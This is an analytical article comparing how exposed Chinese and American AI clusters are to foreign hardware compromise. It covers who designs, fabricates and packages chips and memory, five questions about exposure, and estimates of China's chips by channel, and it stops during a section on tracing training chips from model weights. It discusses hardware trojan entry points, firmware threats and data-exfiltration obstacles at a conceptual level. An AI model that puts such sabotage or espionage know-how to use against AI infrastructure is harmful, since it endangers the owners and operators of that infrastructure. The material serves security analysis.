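# Foreign hardware compromise in Chinese and American AI clusters: who makes the chips, memory and packages

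## What a trust point is and how AI hardware can be compromised

An AI cluster is a collection of specialised chips, often tens of thousands, that work together to train and run AI models. No country makes every part of one. American clusters mostly use chips that Nvidia and a few other American companies design and factories in Taiwan make. China's leading AI developers use both Nvidia chips and Chinese ones, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line. Some Ascend chips contain silicon from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. A part made or handled abroad could, in principle, have been altered without the cluster owner's knowledge.

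A hardware compromise is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip, a board or its firmware (the low-level software that runs inside a component) that lets someone spy on, disable or degrade it. A hardware trojan is such a change made to the circuit itself during design, fabrication or packaging. Owners can test and inspect what they buy, but ordinary tests check a chip's intended functions and rarely check for extra ones. Owners therefore have to trust particular companies, sites and people whose work they cannot fully check afterwards, and each of these is a trust point. Chinese and American clusters both have many trust points, and the dispute is over which country's are more vulnerable to the other.

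### The package and the cluster around it

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, notes that "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that holds several. In an AI accelerator, the logic die does the computing, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it. Each stack is a pile of memory dies on top of a base die, which contains its own logic and connects the stack to the logic die. The logic die and HBM stacks sit on an interposer, usually a passive slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate, which carries the connections to the circuit board, according to SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's Blackwell package joins two large logic dies to eight HBM stacks.

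These parts offer an attacker very different opportunities. A passive interposer has wires but no transistors, so it leaves little room for a hidden circuit. The logic die handles everything the accelerator computes. HBM holds the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the gradients that adjust them, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guideline from the American standards agency NIST.

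Accelerators sit in servers, each with a host processor that runs the operating system and assigns work. Network chips move data between accelerators within a rack and between racks, and optical modules convert the electrical signals into light for the fibre links. Each server's board also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators monitor the machine, restart it and update its firmware remotely, even when the operating system is down. The cluster also depends on transformers, backup power supplies, cooling equipment and the industrial controllers that run them. Someone who sabotages a transformer can stop a cluster without access to its data.

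### Who could alter a chip between design and rack

A chip begins with a designer such as Nvidia or Huawei, which draws up the circuit, licenses ready-made blocks from other companies for some of it, and uses design software to turn the result into a physical layout. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains these steps. The designer could add almost anything to the chip, and a dishonest vendor of licensed blocks or design software could do the same without the designer's knowledge. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) lists both kinds of vendor as entry points, alongside the foundry.

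*Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) states as a rule that the earlier a trojan enters the design, the wider its impact and the less it costs. If ten companies license the same block, one change to it would spread to all ten companies' chips. This breadth is also a problem for a state that wants to harm only its rival, since its own clusters, or its allies', may use the same block.

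The designer then sends the layout files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. A mask maker, sometimes the foundry itself, turns the files into photomasks, which work roughly like stencils, and the foundry prints the pattern on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, consider who could interfere. The possible attackers include someone who intercepts the files on the way, someone who breaks into the foundry's file storage, and a single employee with access to intermediate files. None of them needs the whole factory to take part. A malicious foundry has almost arbitrary control over the silicon. They judge that no practical defence exists against an unrestricted attacker, so their study assumes a more limited one. A later software update cannot remove a change in silicon.

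The foundry could tamper with chips for some customers and not others. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) notes that it could also alter only part of a batch, if the target is worth the cost of a second set of masks. An inspector who cuts open a few chips from that batch would then learn little about the others.

A memory maker designs its own dies and usually fabricates them, though it may spread the work over several plants or send layout files to outside ones. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) considers deliberate changes to memory cells or the circuits around them, as well as fraud in which dealers sell used or relabelled memory as new. Such fraud undermines provenance, the documented chain of makers and handlers. A buyer who goes through intermediaries may not know who made the part in the package or who has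 handled it.

A packager then joins logic and memory, and someone tests the result. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper (Rekhi, Amberiadis et al., 2025), calls testing a critical stage because a corrupt tester could approve altered chips. It also holds that nobody can insert a trojan into the chip after packaging. Later handlers can still compromise the hardware in other ways. A server assembler can fit a different component on the board, and a shipper, or anyone who intercepts the shipment, can open the crate. The firmware signer, who holds the cryptographic key that authorises new code for a chip, can change how the hardware behaves years after the sale. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant that AI data centres face, because firmware runs beneath the operating system and survives when an administrator wipes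 and reinstalls that system.

Rekhi and colleagues score the danger of trojan insertion from 0 to 10, depending on who takes part. A conspiracy of designer, integrator (who combines the licensed and original blocks) and manufacturer rates 10, compared with 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. They reason that the designer knows the circuit well enough to hide a change behind a very rare condition, whereas a manufacturer has to squeeze extra circuitry into a finished layout. The scores are relative judgements, not measurements. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* suggests the manufacturer may be the greater concern, because careful study of the design files can reveal a trojan from the design stage, while one from the foundry is much harder to find.

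I think it is possible to reconcile these once we ask who is looking.

A company that owns a chip design can study its design files and keep a reference layout, a file of the chip's geometry that an inspector can compare with a finished die. A customer who buys a finished chip usually has neither the design files nor the layout. Huawei is therefore better able to check whether the foundries that make its Ascend dies have compromised them than a Chinese buyer of Nvidia chips is to check whether Nvidia has compromised those chips.

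A compromised part could leak data, such as weights or encryption keys, or stop working, either immediately or on a later signal. It could also keep working but give wrong answers. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which a foundry or block vendor makes an accelerator's arithmetic units wear out early, so that the chip passes its factory tests but makes errors afterwards. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds corruption of the AI model itself. These are all threat models developed by researchers, not records of compromises found in working clusters.

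### Compromise, flaw, control function, dependence

Public debate about foreign hardware often conflates four different things, and the management controller is a good example for distinguishing them.

The controller is a disclosed control function. Its maker advertises that an administrator can switch the server off remotely, and the owner knows this and can restrict who does it. The controller has also had accidental vulnerabilities, such as the leaked credentials and insecure interfaces that Guo and Tomlinson cite, which gave outsiders full remote access. Any capable attacker can exploit such mistakes, whatever the maker's nationality. A hidden compromise would be a controller that somebody had deliberately altered to obey a party unknown to the owner. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) makes the same distinction in silicon, between trojans and leakage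 weaknesses that engineers introduce unintentionally.

Supply dependence is reliance on a supplier who could stop deliveries. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, supplies 70 percent of the world's management-controller chips. Harris and Harris expect that ASPEED is already a target for Chinese intelligence. With that market share, an infiltration could spread widely and a halt in deliveries would be disruptive, but the share is not evidence that an infiltration has happened. Their account relies largely on interviews, and they redact many of the technical details, so outside readers cannot check its more alarming claims.

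Dependence on a supplier and exposure to tampering are separate risks, and an owner can face either one without the other. Huawei is short of HBM, and Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese-made HBM alone its computing output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. This severe dependence would remain even if every foreign HBM stack were free of tampering. An owner who can buy a cable from twenty companies, on the other hand, may still receive one that somebody has altered. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists cables, cooling and power systems among the things that attackers could alter before installation, and it treats the resulting vulnerability and the supply chokepoint as separate harms of relying on Chinese components. The two risks also need different remedies, because a stockpile protects against a halt in deliveries but not against parts that were altered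 before they were stored.

### Five questions about exposure

Exposure, then, is the extent to which a rival state could actually carry out a hardware compromise. Five questions decide it:

1. Who has access to the part, its design files or its firmware, and can the rival state command, persuade or infiltrate them?
2. Can the attacker get the altered part to the right customer?
3. Can the attacker trigger the change later, at a useful moment?
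4. If the aim is to steal information, does it have a path out of the cluster?
5. Would anyone find the change, before installation or after?

An attack can fail on one question, such as how to get data out, even if it looks easy on the others. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which IAPS counts as an obstacle to moving them covertly, and Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security data centres limit the rate at which data can leave. An encryption key takes up only a few dozen bytes, so its size doesn't protect it. An attacker who only wants to ruin a training run doesn't need to get anything out.

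Suppose a government recruits an engineer at a memory maker, who alters the base die of an HBM stack. The die would have excellent access to data, because weights and gradients continually pass through the stack. Targeting a particular customer would be harder, because a memory maker may sell the same product to several accelerator designers, each with many customers. The engineer would have to know which lots go where or accept that some altered stacks will reach the government's own country or its allies.

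The memory stack also has no network connection. It exchanges data only with the processor beside it, so an order from outside would have to arrive through that processor's ordinary traffic. A preset timer would need no order, but whoever set it would have had to choose the date years in advance. Because the stack cannot send data out of the building itself, a spy would need a second compromise in the processor, the firmware or a network card. Rekhi and colleagues stress that this kind of collusion between stages makes a threat considerably worse. A saboteur could succeed by compromising only the memory, since wrong values do their damage inside the package.

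*TrappeD* (2020) proposes memory trojans that leak data and others that cause faults, so the idea is more than speculation, though a research design is far from a compromised product on sale. Faults caused by a trojan would be easy to mistake for ordinary ones. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips already escape factory tests and produce silent errors, and that hardware in the largest clusters fails daily or even hourly. An operator might well replace the accelerator attached to the altered memory stack without investigating further, at least until failures began to cluster in one production lot. On balance, the altered stack is a poor tool for espionage but a more plausible one for sabotage.

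### What "foreign" means to each country

Access depends heavily on where a maker is and whose requests it might heed, and this differs between American and Chinese clusters. Most foreign makers of the chips in American clusters are in places allied or partnered with the United States, with Taiwan supplying logic dies and much of the packaging, and South Korea a large part of the memory. Many foreign makers of the parts in Chinese clusters are in those same places or, like Nvidia, in the United States. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found logic dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC and HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

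Hardware made in friendly territory can still be compromised, however. Harris and Harris count chip fabrication and packaging in Taiwan among America's weaknesses, and they warn that a national AI project built from the existing supply chain could bring parts that China has compromised into its data centres. American data centres also contain electrical equipment made in China, the rival itself. An alliance makes a supplier's management or government less likely to cooperate with the other side, but it does much less to stop the other side from bribing a single engineer.

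TSMC's dies have ended up in both countries' accelerators. Owners in each country have to ask whether the other country's government has someone inside the plant. Chinese owners also have to ask whether TSMC or Taiwan's government would have agreed to help Washington if asked.

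## Three answers to whether China's clusters are more exposed

Chinese clusters could plausibly be less exposed than American ones, more exposed, or exposed in a different way that no single ranking captures. Each answer rests partly on inference, because most of the people whose arguments support it were addressing another question. Chinese officials were deciding whether companies should buy American chips, American politicians were deciding whether to sell them, and analysts were working out who could cut off whose supplies.

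### Less exposed: a chain that answers to Beijing

This case starts from distrust of American chips, which has official backing in China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a reduced-performance chip sold to China. Nvidia denied that there were any. A summons is not a finding that a backdoor exists. It is also not usually a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

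Chinese commentators went further than the regulator. Experts told the state newspaper China Daily that Beijing had "zero tolerance" for chips with backdoor risks (Ma, 2025, *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*). The best-known attack was a commentary titled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?", which news outlets around the world attributed to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The newspaper never printed it, according to China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press. Meng Fanzhe, one of the paper's commentators, wrote it for a WeChat account in a chatty style meant to spread online. The commentary is therefore weaker evidence of the leadership's opinion than those reports implied.

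Beijing's restrictions vary with the work a chip will do. *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, August 2025) reported that the authorities were discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. In December Washington agreed to allow sales of the much faster H200. In *Security woes may loom over H200 in China* (Ma, 2025), Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, said the security concerns were "not baseless" and expected some enterprises to buy the chip while others held back.

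Asia Times reported that other commentators preferred a "twin track", in which companies train models on the H200 and run the finished models on Chinese chips. This makes commercial sense because training needs the fastest hardware. It does less for security because American chips would still do the training, which produces the model's weights and is the work a spy or saboteur would most want to reach.

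The other half of the case is that China is replacing the foreign parts. In *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread from manufacturing to AI* (Ma, 2026), telecommunications analyst Xiang Ligang describes progress "across the entire industrial chain". The article also reports that the Chinese chip designer MetaX began mass-producing an accelerator in May 2026 using an entirely domestic process. Economist Liu Gang concedes in the article that China still lags in advanced manufacturing. Xiang and Liu argue for self-reliance and don't mention tampering, so the claim that a domestic chain is less exposed is an inference.

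The inference is reasonable. Suppose that Huawei designs an accelerator, SMIC (China's leading foundry) fabricates the logic die, the Chinese company CXMT makes the memory, and another Chinese company packages them. Washington could not order any of the four to alter a part, or quietly ask them to. It would have to recruit an employee or break into a network. Beijing could send inspectors into every plant, demand production records and have finished dies compared with Huawei's reference layout. Washington has no such authority over a factory in Taiwan or South Korea, and needs the cooperation of the owner or the local government.

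China's chip supply chain still depends on foreign companies, however. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, finds that the United States and its partners have a monopoly on chip-design software. Foreign companies also hold about three quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment, and SMIC and CXMT depend on them for maintenance. The software could insert a trojan into a Chinese chip design, and an intelligence service could recruit an engineer who visits to service the equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press American allies to stop servicing this equipment. If they stopped, SMIC would find it harder to keep its production lines running, which would hurt chip supply, but exposure would also fall because fewer foreign engineers would have a reason to visit.

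Self-sufficiency may also make it easier for an attacker to target a particular customer. According to Rhodium Group, almost all of China's 7 nm capacity goes to Huawei's smartphone processors and Chinese AI chips. The domestic chain is harder to get into, but an American agent who altered dies on those lines would run little risk of harming American clusters. A Chinese agent at TSMC would have to be more careful, because TSMC also makes chips for Chinese phones.

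### More exposed: American designs in the most important clusters

The premise is that China's best models still depend on Nvidia. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) that Chinese vendors still train on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of leading Chinese models and found traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Fernholz cautions in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that these chips may have been in data centres outside China.

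In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chen Jing of China's Technology and Strategy Research Institute explains why the dependence is hard to escape. Training requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for months, he says, and a developer that changes hardware has to adapt its software and keep data moving efficiently between the chips.

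Su, DePue and Chen describe dependence. Exposure also depends on which government has power over the chip's designer. Washington can pass laws that bind Nvidia, or make a private request. Beijing has no comparable power over the companies that design the accelerators in American clusters. A Chinese buyer also has no reference layout to check Nvidia's chips against.

Some American lawmakers want new functions in exported chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply with a proposed law on location verification, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Foster also plans a bill that would require every advanced processor to check its licence before connecting. These public proposals make it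 harder to dismiss Chinese suspicions as merely a pretext for favouring domestic suppliers, though they don't show that Nvidia has hidden anything in its chips.

American agencies might also reach the chips after manufacture. Fernholz notes that Washington allowed H200 exports only by an indirect route that let it collect a 25 percent tariff. If that route took the chips through American customs, an agency could have opened crates it knew were bound for China, and so targeted Chinese buyers without the foundry's help. No public evidence shows that this happened.

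China's other sources of computing require trust in different parties. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that 24 percent of China's AI computing is rented abroad and another 22 percent comes from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. A developer that rents a cluster in Malaysia has to trust both the company that runs the data center and the one that designed the chips.

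Smuggled chips are hard to trace, because dealers who break export rules have reason to conceal where a server has been. China's Ministry of State Security, its main spy agency, has set up a team to help companies acquire or smuggle chips, according to officials cited by Buckley and Barnes in *China’s spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal*. The secrecy makes it harder to target Chinese clusters from the factory, since an engineer there couldn't know that a server sold to a company in Singapore would end up in Shanghai. But an intelligence service that had penetrated the smuggling network would know, and could swap in an altered server on the way.

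Similar reasoning applies to the Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory in Huawei's Ascend 910C, since Huawei obtained the dies through an intermediary. Now that the United States bans sales of HBM to China, the foreign memory has to come from a stockpile, which Rhodium Group describes as limited. This part of the case relies on sources about export controls and supply, which were not written to warn Huawei about tampering.

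There are two good reasons to doubt this case. Nvidia has a lot to lose, since even the Chinese experts quoted in China Daily said that a confirmed backdoor would badly damage its business worldwide. China's dependence on Nvidia may also be shrinking. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, and Chen thinks existing H20 and H200 chips can sustain Chinese companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese AI labs to rely more on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. If they are right, American export controls will gradually remove the exposure.

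### Differently exposed: each country's weak layer

Rhodium Group explicitly compares the two sides' supply positions, but not their exposure to tampering. It divides the technology into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and converts market shares into scores from 0 to 4. It counts the United States together with the rest of the G7 and partners such as Taiwan and South Korea. China dominates critical raw materials and leads in energy, while the American-led group dominates semiconductors and cloud computing. The grouping makes the United States look stronger than it is alone, because its lead in advanced chips depends on factories in other countries.

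Market share is a poor guide to exposure, though. China controls about 79 percent of the world's germanium production and could slow the construction of American data centres by withholding it, because fibre-optic cables need it, but nobody can hide a circuit in germanium. Somebody could, however, alter the circuitry in the chips that manage a server's power. Manufacturers make these chips on older processes, and Rhodium Group puts China's share of older-process chip production at 40 percent in 2025, up from 32 percent in 2023, so American servers may well contain more Chinese-made power chips in future.

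Much of the American half of this answer relies on warnings from Edouard and Jeremie Harris about Taiwanese fabrication and Chinese infiltration. They also warn about the equipment around the chips. In Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they argue that China makes most or all of the world's supply of many critical data centre components, and that an attack on the right one could close a site for months.

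Chinese companies may also handle American chips. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Aivres, a server builder in Nvidia's highest tier of partners, is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist. A server builder can change what is on a board, regardless of who designed the accelerator. The shipments the newspaper describes went to Southeast Asia, and it reports none to American developers.

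The Chinese half of the answer comes from the regulator's complaint about the H20. Together, the two halves imply that Beijing could most easily reach American clusters through the equipment around the accelerators, plus any agents it has in Taiwanese factories, while Washington could most easily reach Chinese clusters through the accelerator's design. Sabotaged power equipment can only stop a cluster, whereas an altered accelerator might also help to steal its weights. Which country is worse off depends partly on whether its rival wants to steal a model or stop its training. This argument is an inference, because Rhodium's comparison is about supply, the Harrises discuss American sites, and the Chinese regulator's complaint was about an American chip.

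Clusters with different weaknesses can still be ranked, however. If Washington can compromise the accelerators in Chinese clusters and Beijing can compromise only the equipment around American ones, Chinese clusters look more exposed, at least to espionage. The case against ranking them is more convincing if Beijing also has people inside TSMC or the South Korean memory makers, because American accelerators would then be exposed too.

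### Where the answers part

Five disputes account for most of the disagreement.

1. What do the clusters contain? The more Nvidia chips and foreign dies they hold, the stronger the case that China is more exposed. Developers disclose little about this. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looked at the 4,000 models that its users downloaded most and found only one notable lab, Zhipu AI, that had documented training on Ascend chips. There is also a question of definition, since a cluster that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia may not count as a Chinese cluster at all.

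2. Does an American designer's control over its chips amount to a compromise? In December 2025 Nvidia described its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, as optional. A year later it said that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the software to verify where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Because Nvidia announced the requirement, it is a control function and not a hardware compromise. A Chinese owner may find the distinction unhelpful, because a licence check that stops a chip from connecting could be as disruptive as a secret off switch.

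3. Could a foundry target a customer it did not know? If TSMC believed that it was making dies for somebody else, it had no reason to prepare a special version for Huawei. The case for greater Chinese exposure then has to rely on someone who did know the real customer, or on an alteration that went into other customers' chips too. Smuggled Nvidia chips raise the same difficulty.

4. Is China's domestic chain closed to foreign intelligence? The case for lower Chinese exposure needs it to be nearly closed. Chinese ownership doesn't stop Washington from recruiting an employee, and the foreign design software and maintenance engineers are further ways in.

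5. Would anyone find the tampering? Jin Mei, a writer in Guangdong, told Asia Times that someone must verify the absence of a backdoor and that Nvidia's assurances are not enough. If inspections are reliable, Huawei's reference layouts give it a good deal of protection even for dies made in Taiwan. If they aren't, the comparison between China and the United States turns mainly on who can get access to the parts and direct them to the right customer.

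## Which chips Chinese frontier developers use

Nobody outside China has an inventory of the country's AI clusters. Hugging Face found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40 percent of the models it examined. Outside analysts therefore work from company accounts, customs records, indictments and reporting on chip dealers, and their estimates have wide ranges.

The usual unit for counting AI chips is the H100-equivalent, which is the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about two and a half, and most Chinese chips count as less than one. The unit doesn't include memory, which matters a lot for some work. Nvidia's H20 has only about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed, but it has so much memory bandwidth that it may be better than an H100 at running trained models.

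That caveat comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates that all the chips available to Chinese companies add up to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | Range | Designer | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia, a few from AMD | TSMC |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Nvidia | TSMC |
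| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Mostly Nvidia | TSMC |
| Designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Huawei (over three quarters), others | TSMC and SMIC for Huawei; others mostly unclear |

If all the rented chips are American designs, American companies designed about 68 percent of this computing power. Without the rented chips, which are in other countries, the share falls to about half. The Institute for Progress figures in the previous section show less rented and more smuggled computing power. But in both counts, smuggling and renting together account for roughly half of China's computing power, and these two channels are the hardest for outsiders to measure.

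### Chips bought legally, and licences that led to few deliveries

Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips until October 2022, when the US government restricted their export. Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that stayed just within the rules, first the A800 and H800 and later the H20. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government restricted those too in April 2025. H20s make up nearly half of the computing power China has bought legally.

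Nvidia sold these special models only in China, so an attacker who altered the H20's firmware could be fairly sure of hitting Chinese clusters and not American ones. With an ordinary H100, the attacker would have to worry about where the chip went.

The H200, which Washington cleared for China in December 2025, is the same chip Nvidia sells elsewhere. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, a congressional committee disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips by the end of May 2026. Companies had asked for 3.4 million. Tencent received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000.

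Very few of these chips arrived. By May about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July a Commerce official said that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped them. H200 sales to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

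This is partly because the two governments made incompatible demands. American regulators required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). The approved chips would have added about as much computing power as all the Chinese-designed chips in ChinaTalk's table, so counting licensed chips as delivered would greatly overstate China's supply.

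Two of the companies that Washington licensed, New Matrix and Maginfra, were to assemble H200s into servers for other customers. Reporters who visited their listed addresses found empty offices. Analysts believe that Maginfra is an offshoot of the server maker Inspur. A buyer has to trust whoever assembles its servers. A Chinese buyer would at least be relying on a Chinese assembler here, but it might struggle to find out who had put its servers together, or where.

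### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch reached this figure by estimating the same quantity in two different ways.

One calculation by Epoch starts with the roughly 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing. Most of these chips come from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appears to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Epoch lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account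 for undetected smuggling, which gives a median estimate of 530,000.

The other calculation starts with the grey market inside China. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the likely sales of each and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gives a median of 700,000. It is reassuring that the two estimates are close, but both are uncertain because journalists and prosecutors don't know how much diversion they have missed. Epoch assumes that somewhere between 10 and 80 percent of it has come to light. ChinaTalk's model is similarly sensitive to new evidence. News of the Supermicro case alone raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

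The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) reports Epoch's range as a number of GPUs, but the range counts each B200 as more than two units, and many of the smuggled chips are B200s. Epoch's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is 466,000.

### Chips rented abroad

Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use remotely. American export controls mostly restrict where chips go, not who uses them remotely, so a customer in Shenzhen can legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

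ChinaTalk calls its figure of about a million rented H100-equivalents "the mother of all uncertainties". It adds up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplies the total to account for undiscovered ones. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American company Oracle.

According to ChinaTalk, delays in the connection to China probably rule out using these chips for large training runs. One reader replied that delay should not be an obstacle to training and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data probably matter more. The reader seems to be right about delay, because during training the chips exchange data mainly with one another within the site, and very little has to travel to China. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, has also alleged that Moonshot AI used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training.

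### Ascend and other Chinese chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend units in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 figure matches Huawei's reported expectations and amounts to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly as much as all the Chinese-designed chips in ChinaTalk's count, so the Chinese-designed share of the fleet is growing quickly. Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and would be no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges.

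Epoch divides Huawei's 2026 output into 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 older 910Cs, based largely on the memory Huawei can get. Many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC. SMIC makes the 950PR on N+3, its most advanced process in mass production, and the 950DT uses the same logic die. If SMIC makes all the 950 dies, at most 29 percent of the Ascend units produced in 2026 contain Taiwanese logic dies. Older units remain in service, so Taiwanese dies will stay in Chinese clusters for years after Huawei uses up its stock.

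Other Chinese designers have shipped many chips but not much computing power. ChinaTalk gives these estimates:

| Designer | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |

ChinaTalk doesn't name the foundries. SMIC probably made at least some of the recent models, because China's own 7 nm capacity goes mainly to Huawei's phones and to Chinese AI chips. Older models may have been made abroad. To assess a Cambricon or Hygon chip, its owner would need to find out which foundry made that generation. This gap is fairly minor, since all the Chinese designers other than Huawei together account for only about 7 percent of ChinaTalk's total.

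Sales figures can overstate Chinese companies' break with American chips, because these companies still own chips they bought earlier and continue to rent and smuggle others. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2026 that the company's share in China had "dropped to zero", but he was talking about new sales.

### Training on one chip, running on another

Developers use chips to train models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Inference needs far fewer chips working together at once than training does. A saboteur who wants to ruin a model has to reach the training chips, but a thief can target either set, because the inference chips also hold a complete copy of the weights.

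In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) searched six Chinese companies' job requirements for clues about which chips they use. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up inference with Nvidia's software, but in another advertisement it preferred candidates with experience of Ascend and Cambricon chips. Wu, Denain and Ho's best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the initial training of large models. Developers do use them for later adjustments to large models and for training small ones. Zhipu AI, for example, says that it trained GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips. That model has 16 billion parameters, which is probably a tenth to a hundredth the size of the largest Chinese models.

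Software is a large part of the explanation. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. DeepSeek reportedly had these problems when it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

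DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei's Ascend chips but could have been trained on American ones. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to adapt the model to Ascend, and did not offer the same to Nvidia or AMD. Huawei announced support across its Ascend server range on the day of release. The release is often taken as evidence of independence from Nvidia, but Huawei's support was for inference, and the Ascend 950PR is primarily an inference chip.

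This division may not last. Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind, and The Korea Times reports that DeepSeek will train its next major model on Huawei chips. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on its own clusters of specialised AI chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. Huawei also has a large Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia, though Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts its capacity at 7 percent of the world's largest AI data centre's.

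### Traces of Nvidia chips in published weights

Will DePue's analysis, published on 12 November 2026 under the name Unemployment Labs, is the best technical evidence so far of which chips Chinese developers used for particular models. In a post on X, he claimed "conclusive forensic evidence" that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their newest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but he is more cautious in the report itself.

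The method relies on how software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers before training. The software generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The GPU divides the work among many parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same three numbers end up in positions 1, 41 and 81. The positions of the numbers are therefore a clue to which chip generated them. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 processing units, and its GB200 and GB300 have 152.

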